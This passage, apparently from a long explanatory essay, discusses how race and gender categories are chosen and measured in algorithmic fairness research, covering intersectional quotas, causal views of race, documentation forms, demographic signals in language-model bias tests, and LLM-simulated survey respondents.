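*DeGraffenreid* depended on such a count. The strongest evidence against General Motors was that it had hired no Black women before 1964. That zero is one entry in a table of race by sex, and separate totals for Black workers and for women would have hidden it. The table couldn't show why the company had hired no Black women or what the law should do about it, but it made both questions hard to avoid.

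Researchers can also go beyond listing combined groups and study what causes the inequality between them. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Health Disparity Research* (2020) takes the intercategorical approach to heart health among Black and White men and women in the United States. It estimates how much of each group's gap with White men would remain if education and experiences of discrimination were distributed as they are among White men. The survey did not measure sex and gender separately, though, so the researchers still had to assume that one reflected the other.

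Combined groups can also help to correct unfair decisions. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, analyse an employer who undervalues people from certain groups, and undervalues those who belong to several even more. Suppose that 400 people apply for 100 jobs, with 100 applicants from each combination of two races and two genders. Ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, but the employer halves the scores of Black applicants and halves the scores of women, so Black women keep only a quarter of their true score. The employer then hires the people with the highest remaining scores, subject to any quotas. The numbers hired, calculated here, would be:

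| Quota | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Total ability compared with fair hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 89% |
| At least 50 women and at least 50 Black people | 33 | 17 | 17 | 33 | 98% |
| At least 25 people from each combined group | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

With separate quotas for race and gender, half of those hired are women and half are Black, so auditing race and gender separately would show no gap. But a Black woman counts towards both quotas, which leaves more places for White men and fewer for White women and Black men. This is a milder form of the pattern Kearns and colleagues described, with the favoured groups reversed, and it arises from quotas meant to prevent unfairness.

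Mehrotra and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, separate quotas always lose some ability. In one family of cases, even the best separate quotas recover at most eight ninths of what an unbiased employer would achieve. Quotas roughly proportional to the size of each combined group recover almost everything, even if nobody knows how biased the employer is. The proof assumes that true ability has the same distribution in every combined group and that the employer records each applicant's groups correctly. It does not address whether such quotas are legal. An employer with 100 jobs could not hire someone from each of 210 groups, so anyone using this method would still have to decide which combinations matter most.

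## Can race or gender be treated as a variable?

Even a detailed table of combined groups gives each person one value for race and one for gender. Some critics object to this format itself, arguing that race is a relation between people and institutions, so better categories can't fix data that record it as an attribute of a person.

### Race as a relation

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes race in the United States as a system of ranked statuses that institutions and other people assign, partly according to appearance, class and ancestry. Being a foreigner is similar, because it depends on a country's laws as well as on the person. If a border moves, everyone in a town can become a foreigner even though nothing about them has changed.

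American courts once assigned racial status directly. A 1790 law allowed only a "free white person" to become a citizen by naturalisation. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, a man from Punjab, because he was not White, although it accepted that he was Caucasian.

Benthall and Haynes also question the race data behind the COMPAS dispute, which came from a sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They think racial bias is far more likely to come from the human judgements that produce and interpret such data than from the model. This is hard to check because nobody seems to know how the office recorded race. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues report that Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who analysed COMPAS,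 told them he did not know.

Hanna and colleagues argue that treating race as a fixed attribute draws attention away from the institutions that produce inequality. Suppose Black defendants in a dataset have more previous arrests. An analyst looking at a column for race and a column for arrests might attribute the difference to Black people themselves, when the cause could be heavier policing of their neighborhoods.

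This is a good reason to interpret a race column carefully, but it does not show that datasets should leave race out. Marital status is also a relation, and it is easy to record on a form. Hanna and colleagues themselves consider it important to measure race to find out whether systems work worse for some groups. Their argument implies that a dataset should also record who assigned each person's race, and for what purpose.

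### What it means to change only a person's sex

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object more specifically to causal models, which describe how some variables affect others. In the standard model of Berkeley's 1973 admissions, sex affects which department people apply to, and both sex and department affect whether they get in:

department = f(sex)

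admission = g(sex, department)

To look for discrimination by admissions staff, an analyst keeps the department the same and changes only the applicant's sex:

direct effect in mathematics = g(female, mathematics) − g(male, mathematics)

The model assumes modularity, which means each equation describes a separate mechanism that could change without affecting the others. For example, if women and men began applying to mathematics in equal numbers, an applicant's sex would still influence the staff as it does now.

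Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption. People think of mathematics as a male subject, partly because more men study it, and such expectations are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. They call this relation constitutive, meaning that the parts make something what it is. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom, for example, is no longer water. A cause, by contrast, comes before its effect, as when a rock breaks a window.

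Their main analogy is with Catholicism. A researcher could easily ask how employers treat a Catholic who rejects the Pope's infallibility. But if the whole Church gave up that doctrine, being Catholic would mean something different and might have different effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be unfair, but it would differ from rejecting women because earlobes have no wider social importance. They conclude that a model that isolates sex from its social meaning leaves out what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

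The argument is strong against predictions about a different society, such as how Berkeley would treat women if they chose departments as men do, but weaker against experiments in the present one. Changing the sex on a single application does not alter what sex means to the staff, so researchers can use the change to see how staff respond to that meaning now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can make such changes, but doubt that the results isolate an effect of sex itself. The earlobe example explains why discrimination is wrong, but a test can detect unequal treatment without explaining why it is wrong.

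### Race as a bundle of sticks

Statisticians had an older objection, which Paul Holland summed up in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation". Since no experimenter can assign people a race, it seemed impossible to measure its effect. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) responded by studying how others perceive a person. For example, an experimenter can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a résumé.

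Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, extend this approach by treating race as a collection of elements, such as names, skin colour and neighbourhood. They propose two ways to study these elements. One is to expose people to a racial cue and observe their response. The other is to compare people in the same racial group who differ in one changeable element, such as Black families who won a lottery for housing in a richer area and those who lost.

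If race affects people from birth, their schooling, income and address may all be partly results of it, so an analyst who adjusts for them removes some of the effect. The second design also helps with this problem, because an element that can change later in life, such as address, has fewer consequences to untangle. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), Wasow and Sen call this only a partial solution. They also look for cues closely linked to race, such as surnames. About 90% of people named Washington are Black, compared with 0.1% of those named Yoder.

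### Both views tested on one hiring experiment

Suppose that a researcher sends employers résumés with equal qualifications. Each has a name typical of either White or Black Americans and an address in either a rich or a poor neighbourhood, both chosen at random. These invented figures show how often employers call the applicant back:

| | Rich neighbourhood | Poor neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 30% | 20% |
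| Black name | 25% | 10% |

Sen and Wasow's approach is useful here. Replacing a White name with a Black one lowers the callback rate by 5 points in the rich neighbourhood and 10 in the poor one. Changing the address from the rich neighbourhood to the poor one lowers it by 10 points for a White name and 15 for a Black name. An employer could respond by hiding names, addresses or both from the staff who choose whom to call.

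However, the effects of the name and the address cannot be cleanly separated. The rate for a White name in the rich neighbourhood is 20 points higher than for a Black name in the poor one. If the researcher changes the name first and then the address, the name accounts for 5 points and the address for 15. In the opposite order, each accounts for 10. Both calculations are correct, so the name has no single share of the gap.

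Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would expect the same address to mean different things for different people. Their 2024 paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, discusses a prosecutor who reads about arrests in a mostly Black neighbourhood, where a Black suspect seems "expected" and a White one "unexpected". The invented figures fit this view but do not prove it, since an ordinary causal model can also let the effect of an address depend on the name.

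Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides wrongly assume that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Suppose that there are equal numbers of Black and White applicants, and that 80% of White applicants but only 20% of Black applicants live in the rich neighbourhood. Overall, half of all applicants live in each neighbourhood. The researcher can then calculate two effects from the same four rates:

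all-else-equal effect = 0.5 × (30 − 25) + 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 7.5 points

within-race effect = (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20) − (0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10) = 15 points

The all-else-equal effect compares applicants who have the same address and differ only in name. The within-race effect compares White and Black applicants, with each group at the addresses where its members tend to live. The same experiment can estimate both effects, because they differ only in how they weight the addresses.

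The choice can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates, and found an all-else-equal effect indistinguishable from zero but a clearly positive within-race effect. Leavitt also discusses a 2010 study in which Adida and colleagues found that French employers favoured Christian applicants over Muslim ones. To isolate religion, they gave both applicants a Senegalese background, which left out the groups at the centre of the French debate, Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin.

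A within-race effect can also appear when employers ignore race. If they ignored names and called back 30% of applicants from the rich neighbourhood and 10% from the poor one, the all-else-equal effect would be zero and the within-race effect would be 12 points. Whether those 12 points count as racial discrimination depends on whether an address is an acceptable reason to reject someone.

Leavitt therefore also allows mixed comparisons, which hold the acceptable reasons equal and let everything else vary. Some health researchers already do this by comparing Black and White patients with the same medical needs but not adjusting for income. Deciding which reasons are acceptable is a moral judgement as well as a statistical one. If the researcher publishes all four callback rates, readers who disagree can calculate the comparison they prefer.

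*Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often fails to meet the conditions for inferring causes. This caution matters little for the hiring experiment, in which the researcher assigned names at random, but much more for a claim that race causes a difference in lifetime earnings.

### What fairness researchers did in practice

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined how researchers made these choices in papers from FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. They selected papers from 2018 to 2020 that mentioned race and had terms such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" in the abstract. After they removed irrelevant results and five short abstracts, 60 papers remained.

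Abdu read each paper line by line. She recorded which racial categories it used, how it classified multiracial people and what reason it gave for its choices. She also noted what it treated as the difference between racial groups, such as legal protection or social status, and which values it expressed. She started with a list of codes from earlier scholarship and added codes when a paper used an idea missing from the list. She then went through all the papers again with the longer list.

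Of the 60 papers, 24 mentioned race without using racial categories. Another 12 used only an abstract variable, leaving whoever applied the method to decide what the groups were. The remaining 24 used specific categories:

| Categories | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Black and White | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-White | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers used several sets of categories. The 24 papers used 14 different sets, none of which matched the US census exactly. Only three papers explained what they did with multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, another counted them as "other", and the third left them out.

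Nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their categories, as did 13 of all 60. Five cited relevance to the setting, four earlier research, four the available data, four technical limits, and three scientific qualities such as reliability. One paper had no data on sensitive attributes, so its researchers used the first two-valued column in the dataset. That may be enough to check that an algorithm runs, but not to show how it treats a racial group.

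Papers can reasonably use different categories, since testing a camera and auditing a lender may require different ones. The lack of reasons for these choices is a more serious problem, because readers can't tell whether researchers chose categories that suited the setting or ones that happened to make a disparity disappear.

These counts come from one conference's first three years, so they may not describe current practice. Abdu did all the coding, and no second reader checked it. Some researchers may have explained their categories in supplementary files, which the study did not cover.

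### Do methods for race also work for gender?

Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that anyone who applies a method designed for one kind of discrimination to another should justify doing so. This includes methods with an abstract variable, which can seem equally suitable for race, gender, age or disability.

Psychologists have long measured prejudice by asking whether people would marry a member of another group. This can reveal racial prejudice, but a heterosexual man's willingness to marry a woman is little evidence of whether he is sexist. Similarly, an address helps an analyst guess someone's race because many American neighbourhoods are segregated, but it is almost useless for guessing gender, since men and women usually live in the same places.

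Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman contradicts what that person has said. American courts are also stricter about a government's use of race than its use of gender, so a government algorithm might lawfully adjust its decisions for gender but not for race. The main American law against age discrimination in employment protects people aged 40 and over, so arbitrary age bands could group protected people with unprotected ones.

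Wang accepts that some methods may work for more than one kind of discrimination. For example, she notes that a measure of pay gaps may work equally well for gender and disability, and that reusing it could draw attention to a neglected group. She also cites studies of hate-speech detection in which methods for specific groups worked better than general ones. These studies show that differences between groups can matter, but they don't establish how often a borrowed method fails.

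### How categories affect the people in them

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the phrase "making up people" for the way classification can help create the kinds of people it describes. Once a census offers a category such as "Hispanic", officials can publish figures about it and campaigners can organise around them. More people may then start to describe themselves that way.

The classification scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star compare categories to infrastructure. Most people ignore categories that work, as they ignore plumbing, but someone who finds no suitable box on a form notices them immediately.

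Benthall and Haynes describe a more harmful cycle. Institutions and other people place individuals in racial categories, which affect where they live, study and work. This segregation leads to unequal outcomes, which make the categories look like natural divisions between people. Reification is this treatment of a category made by people as a fact of nature.

Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that uses racial categories may reinforce them, but one that ignores race can reproduce existing inequality. COMPAS did not use race as an input and still had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Benthall and Haynes propose that an algorithm should instead look for segregated groups, using data on where people live and whom they know. Designers could then apply fairness rules to those groups without labelling anyone by race.

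Hanna and colleagues doubt that this would avoid reification, because people would still interpret the new groups as races. Facebook's experience supports this doubt. The company let advertisers target users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from their activity on the site and insisted was different from race. The news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could still use the feature to hide housing adverts from Black, Hispanic or Asian American users.

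Grouping people by segregation could also hide some discrimination. If an employer rejected Black applicants who lived in mixed neighbourhoods, a comparison between segregated areas would not reveal it. Hanna and colleagues make the related point that categories suited to research on housing may not suit research on the courts or employment.

Their main reply to the charge of reification is that race "still has power" even though people created it. In the hiring example, employers respond to the names whether or not the researcher records race. Deleting the race column would hide the gap in callback rates without changing it. But recording race could still reinforce the belief that it is natural, so researchers need to explain where their categories came from.

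### Documenting the choice

Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a form for such explanations, called CIRCSheets. Developers of a dataset or model answer 25 questions in five parts:

| Part | What developers must explain, for example |
|---|---|
| Categories | Why they chose these categories and whom the categories might hide |
| Racialisation (how people come to be placed in a racial category) | Who decided each person's category |
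| Cultural context | Whether people will use the data or model in another culture |
| Multiracial and panethnic people | Whether a person can have more than one category |
| Knowledge and background | How well the developers know the setting and whom they consulted |

"Panethnic" refers to identities such as Latino, which cover several ethnic groups and can include people of different races. The question about culture matters because the same label can refer to different people in different cultures. In Australia, "Black" can mean Aboriginal people, so an American who reused an undocumented Australian dataset could badly misread it.

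Mickel filled in the form for the COMPAS data, but many of the answers were unknown, including who decided each defendant's race and how people of more than one race were classified. These gaps are a useful warning to anyone analysing the data. They also show the limits of documentation written after the data was collected, because a later user can't recover what the original collectors never recorded.

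To show why vague categories matter, Mickel trained six versions of a model to predict reoffending, each on a different selection of the racial groups in the data. A label such as "non-White" could describe several of these selections. Overall accuracy ranged only from 67.4% to 68.0%, but the share of Hispanic reoffenders the model identified ranged from 35.6% to 46.7%.

Judging from the percentages, the test included only 45 Hispanic reoffenders, so this range is a difference of five people. The results for African American defendants are more reliable because the test included many more of them. The model wrongly flagged between 34.8% and 41.6% of those who did not reoffend. Leaving out a group also reduced the training data, which may explain part of the variation.

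This experiment supports recording who is in each category, but it does not test the form. Mickel checked the form in conversations with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology. Their advice can help show whether it covers the right subjects. The paper reports no trial with developers, so it does not show whether using the form leads them to choose better categories. Mickel warns that the form will be less useful if developers treat it as one more checklist. Researchers could test the form by giving it to a random half of a set of development teams, then comparing the two groups' categories and how well outsiders could tell who belonged in each one.

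## How do these choices enter tests of language models?

Each record in a hospital dataset or a police test belongs to a person whose race somebody wrote down. A bias test of a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually involves no real people. The tester writes a prompt (the text the model responds to), adds words that suggest the user's race or gender, and checks whether the answer changes. The tester has to choose these words because nothing else in the test identifies the group.

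### Ways to signal a group

| Signal | What the test measures | What else the signal can change |
|---|---|---|
| A first name, such as Tyrone | Whether the model reacts to names common in a group | The user's apparent class, age and religion |
| A stated identity, such as "User is a Black male" | Whether the model reacts to the label | How sensitive the subject seems |
| A dialect | How well the model serves people who write that way | Formality, region and the wording of the question itself |
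| An earlier conversation | Whether the model reacts to what a group's members have asked before | The topic and length of the prompt |
| A described person | How the model portrays or imitates someone with that profile | Whatever other details the description includes |

A tester who replaces the name Walter with Tyrone probably changes the user's apparent age and class as well as their race. Muhammad suggests a religion as well as an ethnicity. Testers also lack suitable names for some groups. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) notes that there is no established list of non-binary first names for some races. Stating the user's identity in the prompt avoids these problems, but few people mention their race when they ask about something like back pain.

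Each signal also comes in several versions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) states the identity either in the user's message or in the developer's instructions to the model, and uses earlier conversations from both real people and a language model.

A tester who wants to know how a model treats Black users as they usually appear in its inputs may want to leave the class signals in, as with the address in the hiring experiment.

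### The same questions with different signals

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different signals of a user's race or gender lead to the same conclusions about bias. They wrote thousands of requests for advice about whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They then added names, stated identities or earlier conversations, or translated the request into African American Vernacular English. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer versions, and to two smaller models, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2.

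For every question, the researchers calculated how far a signal moved the model's answer from its answer without one. These shifts had a correlation of about 0.98 when the same kind of signal suggested a Black user and then a White user, but only about 0.66 when different kinds of signal all suggested a Black user. The kind of signal therefore affected the answers more than the race it suggested.

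Three models and three subjects gave nine comparisons between Black and White users. In eight of them, the average result for Black users was higher than for White users under one signal and lower under another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The same happened in eight of nine comparisons between men and women. A tester who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender, although the majority could itself be wrong.

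Many of these gaps were small. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and White users. The largest gaps from dialect, in OLMo-2, were only 4% to 8%. With so many prompts, a small difference can easily be statistically significant, so the reversals are better evidence against relying on one signal than of serious harm in either direction. The test also allowed only short answers, such as "yes" or a number.

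*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more requests when the user claimed to be Black, but fewer when the request imitated Black American dialect. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, most models' decisions seemed less biased when a name replaced an explicit label, so an audit that used only labels would have reported a different level of bias from one that used only names.

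### Why the signals disagree

One reason is that a model may not recognise the group. Tonneau and colleagues separately asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. These are the shares of prompts with a Black signal for which each model answered "Black":

| Signal | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
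| Names | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

If a test that uses names finds no gap, that is weak evidence that the model treats Black and White users alike, because the model may not have connected most of the names with a race. The ranges for names come from three different name lists, so the choice of list also affects the results.

The other reason is that a signal can change the answer without suggesting a race. OLMo-2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. The text's reading grade level helped predict the answers for every model and subject. For GPT-5.2, each additional grade level was associated with a recommended salary about $254 lower. This is only a correlation, but it means part of an apparent racial gap could come from sentence length.

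To learn what happens to real users, a tester would also need to know how often they give each signal:

average gap = sum of (share of the group giving a signal × gap for that signal)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recommends $1,000 less to people who say they are Black, $500 more to people who write in African American Vernacular English, and the usual amount to everyone else. If 2% of Black users state their race and another 20% write in the dialect, the model recommends $80 more to Black users on average. If the two shares are swapped, the same model recommends $190 less.

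### From a broad idea to a test

Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) is a social-science measurement task. Their argument helps explain what has gone wrong here. People often want to measure qualities of these systems that are as abstract and disputed as democracy or ideology, which social scientists have been measuring for decades. Wallach and colleagues therefore took their four levels, which run from the broad idea to the data, from political science. Their example is text that demeans social groups; the last column applies the same steps to salary advice.

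| Level | Demeaning text | Salary advice |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by demeaning a group | Everything people might mean by racial bias |
| Systematised concept (an explicit definition) | The number of times a text uses listed patterns, such as comparing women or disabled people to animals, objects or diseases | The difference in recommended salary between equally qualified users who say they are Black and those who say they are White |
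| Instrument | Annotators, their instructions and a rule for adding up the patterns | The prompts, the wording of the identity statement and a rule for averaging the answers |
| Measurements | Scores for a particular set of texts | A gap in dollars for a particular model |

Researchers then check whether the measurements are valid and, if necessary, revise the definition or the instrument. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets more people take part, because someone can object to a definition without being able to read the code. In one evaluation, the list of patterns did not include calling disabled people "inspirational", though a disabled person might well find that demeaning.

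Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often don't define the concept they are testing for. For two older tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, online workers wrote examples from little more than a general description of stereotypes. They had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

How to interpret Tonneau and colleagues' results depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how a model reacts to a user's race, however the model learns of it, then signals such as names and dialect should give similar results, and their disagreement is a failure of convergent validity. But a test of whether a model gives worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect can differ from a test using names without contradicting it. Readers of a report that says only "we found no racial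 bias" cannot tell which of these was tested.

This argument is about method and includes no trial showing that tests designed this way predict harm better. Its critics reply that existing tests "kind of work." That reply has some merit for a quick comparison of two versions of a model, but much less when a company uses the result to claim that a product treats people fairly, because readers then need to know what the company means by fairness.

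### Deciding what would be unfair

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, concentrate on writing that definition. They ask a tester to specify three things:

- the harm or benefit, such as a lower recommended salary
- the morally arbitrary factors, which should make no difference, such as race
- the morally decisive factors, which can justify a difference, such as work experience

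A system is fair in their sense if people with the same decisive factors face the same chances of harm and benefit, whatever their arbitrary ones:

P(outcome | group 1, decisive factors) = P(outcome | group 2, same decisive factors)

This resembles Leavitt's mixed comparisons. The salary questions from Tonneau and colleagues meet the requirement fairly well, because each prompt includes the job, the city and the applicant's education and experience.

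Truong and colleagues use their framework to examine three established measures of stereotyping. One counts words that mark a group as different from a supposed norm, another compares how positive the text is when a prompt changes from one group to another, and the third scores the emotions that words express. All three treat every difference as unfair, although a model that writes a gloomier story about a janitor than about an office worker may be describing harder work and lower pay. The measures also use incompatible scales, and none has a threshold for how large a difference would be a problem.

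It can be hard to separate arbitrary from decisive factors. Truong and colleagues give the example of a paid subscription, which seems a fair reason for better service but can exclude poorer users. Similarly, dialect should not affect salary advice, but a tutor for formal English has a reason to respond to it. The framework doesn't settle such cases, and a developer could call any convenient factor decisive. But it does require the developer to state which factors they treat as decisive, so people who disagree know what to dispute.

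### Language models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers and companies now use language models to answer surveys in place of people. They give the model a person's details, such as age, race and income, and sometimes the person's earlier answers, then ask it to reply as that person would. They want to learn what groups think without surveying their members, so any error in how the model represents a group becomes an error in the results.

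Language models that simulate survey answers often make the members of a group too alike. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the spread of simulated answers within American political parties was between 41% and 91% of the real spread, depending on the model and survey. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found a more extreme lack of variation in GPT-4 and a large Llama model. On a question about abortion, 80% of simulated groups had more than 95% of their members giving the same answer, compared with 40% of real groups.

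Simulated survey answers can also exaggerate the gaps between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared answers from two Claude and two Llama models with real answers to American and international surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. The simulated gaps between groups were typically two to four times too large. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also found exaggerated differences between groups when it built "digital twins" of its own respondents.

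But Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite. They gave eleven open models the profiles of 1,000 people from a Pew survey on economic inequality, along with eight earlier answers from each person. Among 1,281 real differences of at least 5 percentage points between groups, the typical model missed 55%, and the typical simulated gap was about a fifth the size of the real one. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

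Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure a gap. The share of variation that group membership explains is the variance between groups divided by the total variance, so it also rises when people within each group become more alike.

Suppose two groups of equal size average 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 within each. The variance between groups is 0.25 and the variance within them is 4, so group membership explains about 6% of the variation. If a model simulating these groups halves the gap between their averages but reduces the standard deviation within each to 0.25, membership explains 50% of the variation and seems far more important, even though the averages are closer together.

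This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found larger gaps in the percentages themselves. The studies also used different surveys, models, profiles and ways of collecting answers. Wang and colleagues used the probability a model gave each option, and they note that taking a single answer from each simulated person can turn a common view into a nearly unanimous one.

### Following the label instead of the person

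Wang and colleagues also gave the models each respondent's earlier answers paired with another person's profile. In the real survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments such as shares outside a retirement account. In the simulated answers, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income shown in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by the respondents' true incomes.

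The models therefore relied mainly on the label. This makes it unreliable to judge a simulation by whether it reproduces a well-known difference between groups, a popular check, because the simulation can pass while using almost no information about the individuals it is supposed to represent. People usually supply the label in their own profile, but what the model associates with that label presumably comes from text written by many others.

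Given labels, the typical language model reproduced 76% of the real differences in circumstances such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Larger models did better, and the best, including recent commercial ones, reproduced about 60% of all the differences. An ordinary statistical model trained on other people's real answers reproduced 82%, so the language models were missing patterns that the data contained.

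### Crossed groups inside a model

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined whether a language model represents combined groups correctly but fails to use those representations. The study built 169 groups from 15 Pew surveys by crossing two attributes at a time, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. It included only groups with at least 30 respondents, because crossing attributes quickly reduces the number of people in each group.

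Robbani first calculated how far apart each pair of groups was in its real answers. The distance is how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one group's results into the other's. The next step was to describe each group to Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and measure how far apart the descriptions were at 1,089 points inside it. If the model arranges groups as they really differ, the two sets of distances should have a high rank correlation. These are the ranges for the best points, after two corrections for having searched so many:

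| Attributes crossed | Correlation with real differences |
|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and political ideology | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 |

The model represented some groups reasonably well internally, but it was weakest on groups that involved race. Results for those groups also changed more with the wording of the description. A second family of models showed broadly the same ranking.

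The map hardly affected the answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought the model's prediction closer to the new group's real answers by less than 2% of its total error. For a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the figure was 3.9%. This measure counts only movement toward the real answers, so large changes in the wrong direction would also score close to zero. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested reacted much more strongly to labels, so the very small effect may be specific to Mistral. The weakness for groups defined by race is more worrying because it appeared in both model families.

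### What happens to an estimated disparity

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. The answer seems clearer for simulated respondents, which have no opinions to measure. Their answers are at best forecasts of what people would say, and we can check these forecasts only against people's answers.

A disparity estimated from simulated people can be too small, too large or reversed. In a second survey that Wang and colleagues used, six of the eleven models reversed a difference between Americans of Mexican and English origin over whether American ancestry matters for being truly American. If a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 4, an audit that flags gaps above 10 points will miss it. Simulating more people does not help, because the error is systematic.

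Researchers are most tempted to simulate answers from groups that are too small to survey, such as the seven non-binary New Yorkers in the Poverty Tracker. But a model probably has the least information about these groups, and researchers have the fewest real answers to check it against. Robbani's results suggest that the average answer of other groups is a better substitute. For groups defined by age and party, the model's answers had an average error of 0.300 on the study's distance measure. Predicting that each group would answer like the average of the other groups reduced the error to 0.133. Partial pooling uses real answers from other groups in a similar way.

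Wang and colleagues suggest combining simulated answers with a small number of human ones. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected gap = simulated gap for everyone + (real gap − simulated gap among people who also answered)

Correcting the simulated answers with answers from a random sample of people removes the average error in the simulated gap. But the corrected estimate is much more precise than one from the human answers alone only if the simulated answers closely match what individuals say. If the model bases its answers mostly on the race or gender label, a researcher who wants a reliable gap for a small group will need almost as many real respondents as without the simulation.

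## What is lost or gained by not collecting the categories?

Some governments and companies choose not to ask about race or gender. This is still a measurement choice, because it puts everyone in one group.

### What disappears along with the record

If there is only one group, the variance between groups is zero, however differently an organisation treats the people in it. Suppose a letting agency rejects 10% of its applicants, and 10% of its applicants are Black. If it doesn't record race, the rejection rate for Black applicants could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the agency may have rejected none of them, or all of them and nobody else.

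The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need did not use race, so it would have selected the same patients if the hospital had never recorded race. But without those records, Obermeyer and colleagues could not have discovered that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) is mainly about the risks of collecting demographic data, but it also describes a case where missing data did harm. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms. State and local agencies often left it out, which largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data improved.

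Not collecting the categories can also protect a company, whether or not it helps customers. Andrus and Villeneuve note that company lawyers often advise against collecting sensitive data, and that a company may face legal liability if it discovers discrimination but has no plan to correct it.

### Deaths without a denominator

Recording the race of everyone who dies is not enough if nobody knows how many people belong to each group. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans in 2023. From these counts alone, heart disease looks like a much bigger problem for White Americans. To compare the risks, an analyst needs a denominator:

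death rate = deaths in the group ÷ people in the group

With population figures based on the census, the Federation reports, the death rate is 21% higher for Black Americans.

Two population totals would not be enough to calculate that figure. The United States had roughly 42 million Black and 195 million White residents in 2023, not counting Hispanic people. Dividing the deaths by these totals gives about 202 per 100,000 for Black people and 267 for White people, so the White rate is higher. But White Americans are older on average, and heart disease mostly kills older people. The 21% figure must therefore be adjusted for age:

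age-adjusted rate = sum of (share of a standard population at each age × group's death rate at that age)

This requires the number of people in each group at each age. Totals by race alone would have shown a difference in the wrong direction, for the same reason that the exam results reversed in the earlier example.

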